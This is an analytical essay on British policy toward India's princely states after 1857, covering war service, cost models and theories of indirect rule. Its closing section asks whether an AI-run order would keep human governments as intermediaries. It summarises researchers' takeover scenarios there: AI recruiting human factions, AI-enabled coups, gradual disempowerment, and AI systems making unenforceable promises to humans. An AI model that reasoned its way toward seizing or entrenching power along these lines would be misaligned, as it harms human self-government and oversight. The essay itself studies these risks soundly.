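The best-known action of the Imperial Service Troops took place at Haifa, a port in Palestine, on 23 September 1918. Ottoman troops held the town, with machine guns on the approach road and artillery on Mount Carmel above it. They had driven back British armoured cars the day before. The 15th (Imperial Service) Cavalry Brigade attacked with lancers from Jodhpur and Mysore, supported by British artillery. Some of the Mysore men climbed the mountain to attack the Ottoman artillery. The Jodhpur regiment charged towards the town, but soft ground beside the River Kishon blocked its way, so it swung left across the lower slopes of the mountain. It rode over the machine-gun posts and into the streets. The two regiments took about 1,350 prisoners. Eight of their men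 died, including Major Dalpat Singh, who led the Jodhpur charge.

Dalpat Singh was an officer of Jodhpur's army, though the brigade's commander was British. By then his regiment had served abroad under British generals for four years and had given them no reason to fear a revolt like the one at Gwalior. The success at Haifa was also unusual, because the Ottoman army in Palestine was already collapsing. Earlier in the war, cavalry could seldom have charged machine guns with so few losses.

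### How much did it amount to?

Monro put India's contribution at 985,000 combatants, including the soldiers already serving in 1914. Another 472,000 men served as labourers, drivers and other non-combatants. The princely states had about a fifth of India's people. In 1914 their 20,000 Imperial Service Troops equalled about an eighth of the Indian Army's Indian soldiers, but only 2 per cent of the wartime total of combatants.

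This understates what the states gave, because their subjects also joined the Indian Army and some princes helped to recruit them. According to *The War Services of Indian States*, Hyderabad's government paid for a recruiting staff that had enlisted 5,000 men by June 1918. McClenaghan, in *For the Honour of My House*, counts more than 1,600 state soldiers who died in the war. Monro puts all Indian deaths at 36,696.

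The princes' gifts of money were large for individual rulers but small beside the cost of the war. Hansard's *Aid from Princes and People* records 6 million rupees from the Nizam, for one of his own regiments and one of the Indian Army's, and 5 million from the Maharaja of Mysore. Sindhia gave ambulances and six aeroplanes. Gupta's *Indian Contribution to the First World War* (2014) reproduces a 1919 estimate that gifts and war funds from all of India's princes and people came to 200 million rupees. That was about a twentieth of what India spent on the war or gave to Britain for it. Taxpayers in British India paid most of the rest.

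The princes may have helped the British more by keeping their states quiet than by sending soldiers. Early in the First World War, the government sent 32 battalions of British regular infantry from India to England, and it kept only eight in the country throughout the war. It could not have taken this risk if it had also needed to guard against Hyderabad or Gwalior. On this evidence, Canning was right to predict that secure princes would stay loyal in the next crisis. But most of British India, which princes did not rule, also stayed calm, so the princes were not the only reason for the calm.

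### Could a ruler refuse?

In 1909 an MP asked whether the princes were obliged to provide Imperial Service Troops. A minister replied that the scheme was based on the princes' own offers and that the government had always recognised it as voluntary (Hansard, 1909).

The princes did have some freedom. Baroda and Travancore, two of the most important states, had no Imperial Service Troops in 1903, and neither seems to have suffered for it. The Nizam, whose offer had helped to start the scheme, did not order his officials to form his two regiments until late 1892. States could also cut back when they were short of money. In 1902 Jodhpur's second cavalry regiment had little more than half its men, and the government was content to wait until the state could afford the rest.

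But the government had wanted only states with good soldiers, so some states may have stayed outside the scheme without ever refusing to join. Not every state that joined was free to choose. Kashmir supplied more men than any other state, but in the scheme's early years a council set up by the British held its Maharaja's powers. Gwalior made its offer in 1889 through a council of regency, because its ruler, Sindhia, was still a boy. Together these two states provided about a quarter of the force in 1903.

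Treaties are of limited help in judging whether the princes offered troops freely. Jodhpur volunteered cavalry that the British could have demanded under its treaty. But Beatson found no such duty for Junagadh or Maler Kotla, which also raised troops.

Princes were probably more afraid of seeming unwilling. Beatson, an official historian, writes that the rulers who made no offer in 1887 kept silent only because they had already offered everything in 1885, which suggests that even he thought their silence needed an excuse. Gupta goes further, writing that the princes' existence depended on being in Britain's "good books". This is too strong for dynasties that had Canning's guarantees, but a ruler could still lose his powers or find the government slow to recognise his heir.

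Some rulers were eager to fight. Sindhia repeatedly asked to go to the front in 1897, but the government refused because it thought his life too valuable to risk. Sir Pratap Singh, the regent of Jodhpur, was nearly seventy when he took the state's lancers and its sixteen-year-old Maharaja to war in 1914. The Tribune cites McClenaghan's view that rulers acted from honour and duty as well as the hope of awards. Men brought up to think of themselves as warriors had few other chances to fight, since the British had forbidden them to make war on one another.

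The princes therefore had considerable say in how much to give and when, but very little in the war itself. An independent ally could have stayed neutral in 1914, but the princes had given up their foreign relations by treaty, so they were at war as soon as Britain was.

### What the princes gained

The scheme gave rulers better-trained troops, free rifles and a public role in the empire's defence. Sindhia finally served in a war in 1900, on the British commander's staff in China. After 1914 the rewards became more political. The Maharajas of Bikaner and Patiala helped to represent India at the imperial war conferences in London, and Bikaner used his visit in 1917 to press for political reforms in India. The princes' war service also helped them win a promise that the British would hold an inquiry before deposing any ruler.

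The princes who stayed loyal in 1857 had received land as well as honours. The Nizam was among the most generous donors in the First World War, and the British rewarded him with the title "His Exalted Highness". He also wanted Berar, but the British refused to discuss it.

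## Restraint or cheaper control: why the states were kept

By 1918 the British had kept the princely states in place for sixty years, and most princes had stayed loyal and helped in the First World War. Restraint and cheaper control are two very different possible explanations for why the annexations stopped.

The policy was restraint if the British could have gained by annexing more states but held back because of a promise or a principle. If leaving a ruler in place got them the same obedience for less money and risk, the policy was cheaper control. In that case they lost nothing by not annexing, and the Queen's promise of 1858 only announced a policy that already suited them.

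The mere fact that a state survived is poor evidence, because both explanations lead to it. They differ on other points.

| Question | If the policy was restraint | If it was cheaper control |
|---|---|---|
| What did the British do when annexing a state would have paid? | They held back. | They annexed it, or took the gain some other way. |
| How did they treat a ruler to whom they had promised nothing? | They spared him if they were following a principle, but not necessarily if they were only keeping a promise. | They worked out the cost. |
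| Which powers did they take from rulers? | As few as they could. | The ones worth having. |
| What happened when annexation became safer? | Nothing changed. | They began annexing again. |
| What did officials write to one another? | They wrote about duty and good faith. | They wrote about money, men and danger. |

Both motives could also influence the same decision. A Viceroy might keep a promise because it was useful, while the Queen cared about keeping her word.

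### What officials told one another

When Lord Canning proposed the adoption grants in 1860, he praised the loyal states but also gave London a practical reason. His officers were "too few for the work which they have on their hands", and more territory would make it harder for them to run the courts and build public works. The government was also running deficits, which Keen gives as 14 million in 1858–59 and 9 million in 1859–60, evidently in pounds. Canning also feared that another European war, like the one in 1854, might strip India of its British troops.

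Sir Bartle Frere, a member of Canning's council, did not think the policy would leave the states' subjects worse off. He wrote that a prince with a British agent "of average ability" could give them every real benefit of British rule "more surely, easily, and cheaply" than direct administration could. Sir Charles Wood, the Secretary of State, came closer to stating a principle. He wanted Britain to show that it was "as willing to respect the rights of others" as it was able to defend its own, but he recommended this as a way to make the empire last.

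Lord Elgin, Canning's successor, was blunter in September 1862, when he complained to Wood that nobody had separated what was "a policy of circumstance" in Canning's policy from what was a matter of principle. He was sure that Canning's deference to the princes had been "only a means to an end", and that the end was British rule.

These letters support the cheaper-control explanation, but not decisively. Elgin wanted more freedom to correct the princes, so it suited him to read Canning this way. An official asking London to approve a policy would also stress its savings, whatever else he believed. Britain may also have had different reasons for keeping the policy in 1890 than for starting it in 1860, when the treasury was empty.

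### The historians

Thomas Metcalf and Francis Hutchins both describe steady British support for the princes after 1857. Metcalf called the states "islands of self-government in a sea of alien rule" and wrote of a "golden age". If he was right, the British gave their allies something of real value, which is consistent with a policy of restraint.

Keen's objection that rulers lost much of their influence to ministers and clerks seems to support the cheaper-control explanation, but she does not think the British planned this loss. She finds little proof that they set out to make puppets, and asks why they would have worked so hard to educate boys who were meant to be figureheads. She blames their passion for orderly administration, which fits neither explanation well. Restraint would have meant letting a maharaja keep his accounts as he liked, and a government that wanted only cheap obedience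 had little reason to care how he kept them.

Ian Copland, on whom Keen often relies, also stresses the political officers' belief in progress. But he thinks the British failed the princes between 1909 and 1939 by not doing nearly enough to prepare "their clients" to stand alone. Valuing the princes but doing little for their future seems closer to cheaper control than to restraint.

Michael Fisher (1984) makes the clearest case that indirect rule was cheaper than annexation. *Indirect Rule in the British Empire* describes how Residents controlled Indian states through "advice" to their rulers, and how later officials copied this in Malaya and Africa to expand the empire "without the economic and political costs of direct annexation". But the study ends in 1858, and Residents were already cheap when Lord Dalhousie was annexing one state after another. Low cost can explain why the British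 had princely states at all, but not why they stopped annexing them after 1857, unless something else in their calculation also changed.

Barbara Ramusack accepts that the aim was economy. *The British construction of indirect rule* (Ramusack 2008) groups British rule in India with many other empires, from Rome to the Soviet Union, that used local rulers to extend their influence with as little money and as few staff as possible. But she gives the princes a larger role. The British had not created most of them, and princes usually expected political and material benefits from their agreements. *The Indian princes and their states* (Ramusack 2004) describes many princes as skilled politicians who kept considerable autonomy.

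The India Forum gives two examples of princely states evading British demands. Jaipur's rulers hid millions of rupees of revenue for decades to avoid paying more tribute. In 1877 the Viceroy asked the young Nizam of Hyderabad for "loyalty" and "allegiance", and the Nizam's minister translated the words as "friendship" and "alliance", though the Viceroy's interpreter noticed. Ruling through princes was cheaper, but if such evasions were common, the British got somewhat less obedience from a prince than they would have got from one of their own district officers.

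Indirect rule also developed without a master plan. Ramusack (2008), in *The theory and experience of indirect rule in colonial India*, points out that the Company had made its treaties piecemeal, in response to war, debt and the preferences of its agents in India. Officials who later wanted a theory of indirect rule had few documents to build one from.

### Mysore, Dhar and Berar

Mysore looks like the best evidence for restraint, because the British gave up the surplus they would have gained by annexing the state when the old Maharaja died in 1868. Yet Sir Stafford Northcote recognised the heir partly so that he could take over other badly run states without seeming to steal them, and a government that cared only about cheap control could have done the same. Lord Cranborne's hope that a well-governed state would raise Indians' self-respect is harder to explain as a way to save money.

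Dhar is stronger evidence of restraint, although it was a much smaller state. It had little military value, and Canning, who made the practical case for the princes better than anyone, wanted Britain to keep it. Two Secretaries of State overruled him on grounds of fairness. Some other small states also escaped annexation. According to *A Study of British Relations with the Native States of India, 1858–62*, the government decided the fate of about ten states between 1856 and 1862 and took none by lapse. Most were minor, so it gave up little.

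Berar is evidence against restraint. Lord Curzon's permanent lease let the British keep a valuable province and still say they had kept their word. They treated salt and railways in much the same way. They were much more careful to preserve the states' thrones and borders than their internal powers and revenues.

### Upper Burma

Burma was an independent kingdom east of India that had lost its coast to the British in two wars. By the 1880s its king, Thibaw, ruled only the upper part of the country from his capital at Mandalay. In 1885 his government fined the Bombay Burmah Trading Corporation, a British timber firm, about 2.3 million rupees for taking more teak than it had paid for. British officials also worried about France, which had just made a commercial treaty with Thibaw.

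In October Lord Dufferin, the Viceroy, sent Thibaw an ultimatum to accept a British envoy at Mandalay, suspend action against the company and follow British advice in foreign affairs. These terms would have put him in much the same position as an Indian prince. The British found his answer unsatisfactory, took Mandalay in November after a two-week campaign and exiled him to India. On 1 January 1886 Dufferin proclaimed Thibaw's territories part of the Queen's dominions.

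Dufferin had still not settled how to govern them. He considered putting another prince on the throne under British protection, but decided against it after visiting Mandalay in February. Thibaw's court had killed dozens of the royal family in 1879, and the British could not find a surviving prince who seemed both friendly and capable. So they abolished the monarchy and governed directly. Resistance spread through the countryside, and suppressing it took several years and more than 30,000 soldiers and police. In the Shan hills to the east, however, the British kept the hereditary chiefs and gave them sanads.

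The annexation of Thibaw's kingdom makes it hard to see restraint as a general principle, since the Queen had said in 1858 that she desired no more territory. But the British could still have been keeping a narrower promise to rulers whose thrones they had guaranteed, because nobody had guaranteed Thibaw's. The annexation therefore suggests that the guarantees had some effect. The British went to war with Thibaw after a quarrel that began over timber, but they did not annex Manipur, which had a guarantee, even though its leaders had killed a Chief Commissioner.

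Cheaper control explains why Dufferin first asked for a protected king and then considered installing one, but it does not explain the expensive result. He either badly misjudged the resistance or cared more about keeping France out than about the cost.

*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) offers a simpler theory, in which a large difference in power tempts the stronger side to exploit it, and motives are secondary because someone will always find one. This theory fits Burma, but it fits the princely states only if exploitation includes control short of annexation, because Britain stopped annexing them after 1858, when British power relative to the princes was greater than before.

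### How many officers did it save?

For his 1984 study, Fisher compiled biographies of 615 British officials, nearly everyone who served in the "political line" of Residents and agents from the 1760s to 1857. Only a fraction of them served at any one time, since the period spans more than ninety years. If each spent ten years in political work, which is only a guess, about 65 would have been in post at once.

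The Indian Civil Service, which ran the districts of British India, had roughly a thousand members around 1900. British India had about 230 million people, but that figure comes from a different period, so the ratio is only rough. At that ratio, the 64 million people of the princely states would have needed nearly 300 more civil servants.

The government clearly cared about such costs. After 1857 it staffed its political posts mostly with army officers, who by Copland's estimate cost up to 1,000 rupees a month less than civilians of equal standing. But the empire could have afforded 300 officials, and the states' own taxes could have paid their salaries. In Mysore, Europeans' salaries took less than a tenth of the revenue, even after the expensive reorganisation of the 1860s.

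So the saving on officials was probably not the deciding reason for keeping the states, except in the few years after the rebellion, when Canning had neither men nor money to spare. Soldiers cost much more, as Upper Burma showed. An annexed state might need a garrison for years, and a revolt could cost more than the state would ever yield.

### Theories of indirect rule

Ronald Robinson, a British historian of empire, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that European empires depended on local people who chose to work with them. Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, summarise his view that these "collaborators" helped to create, preserve and finally dissolve empires. On this view, Canning's guarantees look like better terms for partners whom the British had nearly driven away. It also helps to explain why the British tolerated so much evasion from the princes, since a prince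 who obeyed every order would have lost his people's respect and, with it, much of his usefulness.

Bührer and colleagues object to the word "collaboration" in Robinson's theory because it suggests treason to many readers, as in occupied Europe during the Second World War. The princes had no Indian nation to betray in 1857. Bührer and colleagues prefer "cooperation" but admit that this can hide coercion, since colonial governments usually turned to force when cooperation failed. They also think Robinson focused too much on elites. In the princely states, a bargain could suit both the Viceroy and the Maharaja while the Maharaja's peasants bore the burden.

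They add that one of the main causes of decolonisation was that colonial governments replaced their traditional partners with bureaucrats and lost touch with the people. If Keen is right about the princes' ministers, the British were doing something similar inside the states and weakening the local authority that had made the princes worth keeping.

Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011) argue in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* that the more centralised a subordinate territory already is, the more likely the dominant power is to rule it indirectly, other things being equal. A conqueror can then use the existing government instead of building a new one. Naseemullah and Staniland (2017) class this argument with theories in which colonial rulers weigh costs against benefits.

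The Indian evidence is mixed. Hyderabad had a working central government and kept its Nizam, while the King of Awadh could not control his talukdars and lost his throne. But the Company annexed Satara even though it acknowledged that the raja governed well. In Burma the British abolished the central monarchy and kept the small hill chiefs, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The theory also cannot explain the timing. The states were no more centralised in 1860 than in 1850, yet British policy towards them had changed completely.

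*On the Origins of Direct Rule*, which deals with armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo, focuses more on timing. It treats indirect rule as a temporary arrangement that outsiders use until they have learned enough to replace the local chiefs. By 1858 the British had already learned to govern most of India, yet they kept the princes for nearly ninety more years. They did take over more and more of the princes' work, so the theory is partly right that rule becomes more direct over time.

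### Control by threat

Padró i Miquel and Yared, in *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), use a mathematical model to ask how a government should punish a local ruler who is supposed to keep order for it. The model works roughly like this:

1. In each period the government either leaves the ruler to prevent disturbances or steps in and does the job itself, with as much force as it chooses. Force hurts both sides.
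2. If the government stays out, the ruler decides how hard to try. The government cannot see his effort. It sees only how large the disturbance is, and a large one may be due to neglect or to bad luck.
3. After a very large disturbance the government steps in for a while and uses more force than it needs to restore order, as a punishment.
4. It then withdraws, and the ruler goes back to trying hard because he fears another intervention.

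The interventions end because neither side can bind itself to future conduct. If the government could bind itself, it would threaten to stay for ever, because that would frighten the ruler most. But punishing the ruler also hurts the government, so it will punish him only if it expects cooperation to resume afterwards. The harsher the punishment, the sooner cooperation has to resume for the threat to be believable.

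The second step closely matches British uncertainty about Holkar of Indore's conduct in 1857, and the later steps resemble the temporary takeovers of Baroda and Manipur. In the model, even a purely selfish government would step in and then withdraw, so giving a state back does not prove restraint or good faith.

Intervention was often cheap for the British because the state's own taxes paid for it, which may be why they could stay in Mysore for fifty years. Canning tried to bind his successors with his written guarantees.

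### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of 1857, and no official is known to have done this calculation.

Suppose a state has a revenue of 10 million rupees a year. If the British annex it, they will spend 7 million on administration and 1 million on a garrison, leaving a surplus of 2 million. If they keep its ruler, he will pay a tribute of 1 million, and the Resident will cost them 100,000, leaving 900,000. Annexation might also provoke a major revolt that would cost 100 million to put down. The British should annex if

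*S* − *pL* > *T*

where *S* is the surplus from annexing, *p* is the chance in any year that the annexation leads to a revolt, *L* is the cost of the revolt, and *T* is what the state yields under its ruler.

| Millions of rupees a year | Before 1857 | Just after 1857 | A quiet generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus if annexed (*S*) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Believed chance of revolt (*p*) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 200 |
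| Expected cost of revolt (*pL*) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Net gain from annexing | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Gain from keeping the ruler (*T*) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Better choice | annex | keep | annex |

Keeping the ruler becomes the better choice when the chance of revolt passes 1.1 per cent, or about 1 in 90. The state and the cost of a Resident are the same in all three columns, so in the example the rebellion changed only how likely the British thought a revolt was. This fills a gap in the argument that the states were kept because Residents were cheap, since a government that thought revolt very unlikely could still annex them. In reality 1857 probably changed the other numbers too, since Canning was short of officials and had seen how useful loyal princes could be.

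Fear of revolt can favour either direct or indirect rule. Broman (2023), in *Indirect rule and mass threat*, notes that some theories predict direct rule when mass resistance is very likely, and others when it is very unlikely. Broman's own model allows for both. In 1856 the authorities in Calcutta and London feared civil war in Awadh and took this as a reason to annex it. Four years later Canning took the danger of revolt as a reason to leave princes alone.

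On the figures in the last column, the British should have gone back to annexing states once the danger had faded, but they did not. One possible reason is that they were honouring a promise that cost them 600,000 rupees a year. Another is that breaking one of Canning's guarantees would have made every other prince wonder about his own, and the chance of revolt might have risen above 1 in 90 again. The British had also found ways to raise *T*, through railways, salt agreements and the princes' troops. If these brought the yield of a protected state up to 1.5 million, annexation would have gained them nothing even in quiet times.

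Cheaper control therefore seems the better explanation of why the policy began and of what the British did inside the states. The promise not to annex mattered more as time went on, because it deterred annexation even after the original danger had passed. Some people, including the Queen and the ministers who returned Dhar, seem to have cared about keeping the promise for its own sake. But the British seldom had to choose between keeping their word and making a large gain, and in Berar, where they came closest to that choice, they found a way to do both. Comparing the costs to the British also leaves out the people who lived in the states, who had no say in the choice although officials often mentioned their welfare.

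### When it pays to keep weaker rulers

The Indian and Burmese cases suggest that a dominant power gains by keeping weaker rulers in place under the following conditions. Not all the conditions need to hold, but the case for keeping the rulers weakens with each one that fails.

- The rulers can do something useful that the dominant power would find expensive to do itself, such as guarding a road, collecting taxes or calming a city.
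- The dominant power is short of officials, money or troops, or expects to need them elsewhere.
- The rulers are too weak to defeat it, cannot easily combine, and have no rival power to turn to. Thibaw's dealings with France counted heavily against him.
- The rulers have more to lose by revolt than by obedience, and they believe that obedience will keep them safe.
- The dominant power can find out roughly what a ruler is doing, and can remove him without destroying his state.
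- It can find a successor whom it trusts and whom the people will accept. The British thought they had one in Mysore and none in Mandalay.
- It can get most of what it wants from the territory without annexing it.
- Annexation carries a serious risk of revolt, or at least the dominant power believes that it does.
- Many other rulers are watching, so that breaking faith with one would alarm the rest. A power that deals with only one weak ruler has less reason to keep its word.

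## Would an AI-run order need human intermediaries?

The British kept the princes mainly because ruling through them cost little and removing them seemed dangerous. AI could change both conditions for a future power. Suppose AI systems controlled so much of the world's weapons, industry and communications that no human government could defeat them. The systems might pursue their own goals or carry out the orders of a few people. In either case, would those in control gain by leaving presidents, parliaments and local councils in office, as the British left maharajas on their thrones?

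An AI-run order might let people survive but abolish their governments, as the Company did in Nagpur. It might also keep governments that no longer decided anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people still vote and hold formal authority, but real power has moved to automated systems. Each time the systems bypass people, human institutions lose some of their ability to judge, until nobody has the expertise or standing to object. Keen found something similar in the princes whose ministers ran their states without them.

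Such a loss may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Depending on AI or temporarily handing power to it is not enough. By this standard, Mysore's ruling family was not permanently disempowered when it lost power in 1831, because it regained power fifty years later.

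### Comparisons with the East India Company

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares AI takeover to Spanish and Portuguese conquests. In a 2023 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel recalled how the East India Company had allied with one Indian kingdom against another until it dominated the subcontinent. His guest, the researcher Carl Shulman, thought hostile AI systems might also get human factions to do much of the work of subduing humanity, but he expected them to need fewer allies if they could make each one much stronger. He also noted that the local peoples who helped Spain overthrow the Aztecs gradually lost their independence.

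According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, the political scientist Allison Stanger likens the Company's slow conquest of India to the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public life. In August 2026, the historian William Dalrymple compared the Company with large technology firms. Common Dreams, which reported on his essay, notes that the Company could also raise its own army, which had more than 200,000 soldiers at its peak.

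These comparisons are all about how a new power rises. Nobody seems to have compared AI with the later British decision to keep the princes, so no critic has tested the comparison made here.

### The protection of being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives the best-known reason to doubt that people would keep much influence. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to work and take part. As AI becomes a better substitute, that need disappears, and institutions can drift away from human interests even if no AI system plots against them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the political result as an effective state run by AI, in which citizens have no way to take part.

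Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizing power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The leader of a coup has always needed soldiers and officials, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do those jobs and would obey him, a handful of people might take over a state with little support.

The Indian evidence fits this argument fairly well. Lord Canning made his most generous promises when he was short of officials, money and troops, and he forgave rebel talukdars because he could not easily subdue them. But the British did not withdraw the promises after regaining their strength, so a ruler can sometimes keep his place after he is needed less.

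States that live on oil offer a modern parallel. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that governments with oil money have little reason to look after their citizens, and that governments living on AI taxes would be no different. But most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman do not live in abject poverty. Their governments spend heavily on them, perhaps partly to keep them quiet. This suggests that people who are not needed as taxpayers may still receive something if they could cause trouble.

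*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that people could lose power without any AI system seeking it. But it argues that this would still require misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, and that power-seeking AI is much more worrying. If institutions merely drifted, human governments might remain in place out of habit, while an AI system that sought power would have to decide whether they were useful.

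### How far AI can already replace human work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a direct measure of how much paid work AI can do. It tests AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

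This is a very fast change, but the index covers only work that people can do remotely and deliver as a finished project, so the 41 per cent figure does not apply to all jobs. The index leaves out nursing, farming, repairing power lines and other physical work. It also does not measure whether an AI system could govern a district or whether the people there would obey it. The British valued Narinder Singh of Patiala for this kind of authority, since several thousand men guarded a road when he told them to.

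### Few administrators

Canning was short of officials, and the government of India had to recruit each civil servant in Britain, ship him out and later pay his pension. An AI order would probably not be short of officials for long. Once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as they have computers for, and every copy can have the same skills.

Physical work might remain scarce for longer. Patel suggested that AI systems would at first rely on complex global supply chains, which might make them easier to disrupt. Shulman thought this would help a little, and added that large computing centres would be easy to identify and more vulnerable. While AI systems relied on those supply chains, human governments that kept factories, ports and power stations running could be very useful to them. This would resemble the theory that outsiders rule indirectly only until they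 learn to do without local chiefs.

But local rulers can remain useful even when administration becomes cheaper. Railways and telegraphs made it much easier for the British to govern India directly. Troops could reach a distant state in days, and Calcutta could send orders there in minutes. Yet the British kept the states, and mostly used the new technology to supervise their rulers more closely.

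One reason is that a technology that makes direct rule cheaper can also make indirect rule more profitable. In the invented state with a revenue of 10 million rupees, annexation pays if *S* − *pL* > *T*, or equivalently if the yearly chance of revolt, *p*, is below (*S* − *T*)/*L*. Suppose AI cuts the cost of administration from 7 million rupees to 1 million.

| Millions of rupees a year, except *L* | Surplus if annexed (*S*) | Yield under its ruler (*T*) | Cost of a revolt (*L*) | Annexation pays if *p* is below |
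|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Only direct rule becomes cheaper | 8.0 | 0.9 | 100 | 7.1% |
| The ruler saves as much and hands over the savings | 8.0 | 6.9 | 100 | 1.1% |
| The same, but revolts become easy to suppress | 8.0 | 6.9 | 10 | 11% |

If the ruler can use the same AI and the dominant power can collect what he saves, the choice between keeping him and annexing his state does not change. The railways had a little of this effect, since the British gained land and jurisdiction along the lines without annexing the states. In the last row, annexation becomes attractive because revolts are easy to put down, so the ability to suppress them may matter more than the shortage of administrators.

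### Local knowledge

A British officer new to a state seldom knew which families were feuding, how much revenue the land could really yield, or whom the soldiers trusted. The prince and his ministers knew, and they could withhold this information from the British, as Jaipur's rulers did with details of their revenue.

An AI order would start with far more information than the British had. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of writing in many languages, and Shulman thinks such systems could also learn from the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. Some knowledge would still be hard to collect, because people do not write everything down and often behave differently when they know someone is watching. But a human official whose only asset was knowledge of his district would have much less to offer than a maharaja's minister did.

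Better information would also make human intermediaries more reliable. In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, the government cannot see a local ruler's effort, so it has to punish him even for bad luck. A government that could see his effort would not have to do this, and he would find it harder to cheat. So surveillance removes one reason to employ local rulers, but also one of the main drawbacks of employing them.

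### Obedience to familiar rulers

This condition may be the most likely, of those that favoured the princes, to hold under an AI-run order. A dominant power that can force everyone to obey may still prefer willing obedience, because force uses resources and can damage what the power wants to control. Most people already pay taxes and follow laws because their own governments tell them to. An AI-run order could use this habit by instructing a president instead of replacing him.

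One limit suggested by the British experience is that the ruler must have real standing with his people. *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa* (2026) describes how the British found no obvious central authority in south-eastern Nigeria and appointed "warrant chiefs". These chiefs had little local legitimacy, and resentment of them led to the Aba Women's War in 1929. Indirect rule worked far better where the British could build on long-established institutions. By this test an elected government would be a good intermediary at first, but it might lose its standing once voters learned that it took orders from machines. The dominant power would then have a reason to hide its control, which the British did not hide in India.

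The other limit is that an intermediary may become less familiar as he becomes more secure. The same paper draws on the scholar Mahmood Mamdani, who describes a "decentralized despotism" in British Africa. Colonial force backed the chiefs and freed them from many customary checks, so they could act as judge, lawmaker and executive at once. Sir Thomas Munro had feared much the same of Indian princes in 1817. So keeping human rulers might not protect the people under them.

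### The risk of revolt

In 1857 the most dangerous rebels were the Company's own Indian soldiers, the sepoys. AI systems that commanded robot weapons would have no human soldiers who could mutiny. But a few people who ruled through AI could face a mutiny by the AI systems themselves. Shulman describes a government whose largely automated army disobeys an order. Such rulers might want human soldiers and allies as insurance, much as the British wanted Patiala as an ally.

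Ordinary people might have much less chance of resisting an AI-run order. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had outlasted the United States with old and simple weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from crushing the insurgents. He thinks an AI order that had no such limits and no shortage of watchers could detect a rebellion as soon as it began. If he is right, the last row of the table applies, and the breakwater argument for keeping local rulers becomes much weaker.

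Jedlička thinks that accounts of a slow loss of power leave out conflict too easily. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that speeds up the loss but not the feedback that might slow it, such as protest, new political coalitions and organised resistance. He adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so the prospect of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before such AI arrives.

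Colonel John Low made a similar point about expectations when he warned that annexing Nagpur would make other princes dread their own deaths. The British defeated the revolt of 1857 but still changed their policy, which shows that even failed resistance can matter. Jedlička does not show that resistance to AI would succeed, but he and Shulman may both be right about different periods. Revolt would be a serious danger while AI systems still needed human workers and had not yet secured their control. Human governments that could keep people calm would be most useful to them during that period. Afterwards, dismissing those governments would be much less risky for an AI order.

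### A promise nobody could enforce

An AI order might promise to leave human governments alone in return for their cooperation. Shulman thinks hostile AI systems might well make such offers, and that people could believe them because the systems would give up little by treating people decently. People would still find it hard to know whether the systems would keep the promise.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a general promise of peace between humans and AGIs would be so weak. AGIs here are AI systems at least as capable as people and able to pursue their own long-term plans. Each side would be better off if both kept the peace, but each fears that the other will strike first. A contract not to destroy one another would not help, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue". Queen Victoria's proclamation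 was similarly weak because no prince could enforce it against her in court.

The British had a strong reason to keep their promises because the other princes and the opposition in Parliament were watching. An AI order would face pressure from other governments only if they could still do something about a broken promise. If they could not resist, their fear would not deter it from breaking promises, however many of them there were.

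Rival AI systems could be a more effective audience. If several of them competed for human workers or allies, one with a record of breaking its word might lose out. Thompson (2025) relies partly on such competition in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, arguing that people could leave a system that took too much from them for a rival. The princes had lost this option by 1818, after the British defeated the Marathas and forbade the states to deal with one another.

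### Trade as an alternative to dependence

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AGIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. People and AI systems could then make many small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. Over time, both would have more to gain by continuing to trade than by attacking.

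This might work even if AI were better than people at everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system can design 100 machine parts or settle 20 village disputes in an hour, while a person can design one part or settle two disputes. In the time it takes to settle one dispute, the AI system could design five parts, but the person could design only half a part. Both gain if the AI system pays the person the value of more than half a part and less than five parts to settle a dispute. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein think it could keep human work valuable for longer than many people expect.

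The argument does not guarantee that the person can earn a living. An AI system might pay for his work and still gain more by putting solar panels on the land that grows his food. Comparative advantage shows that trade is better than no trade, but the stronger side may also be able to take what it wants.

Thompson concludes that even a single AI system with no rivals would hold back from taking everything. If it expected to live off what people produced for a long time, ruining them would reduce its own income, so it would behave like a "rational autocrat". The same reasoning supported tribute in India, because the British needed Indian taxes and soldiers. But it applies to an AI system only if people produce more for it than it could get from the same land and energy without them. Patel noted in his conversation with Shulman that a conquered country's people are a large part of its value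 to a human conqueror, but need not be to an AI.

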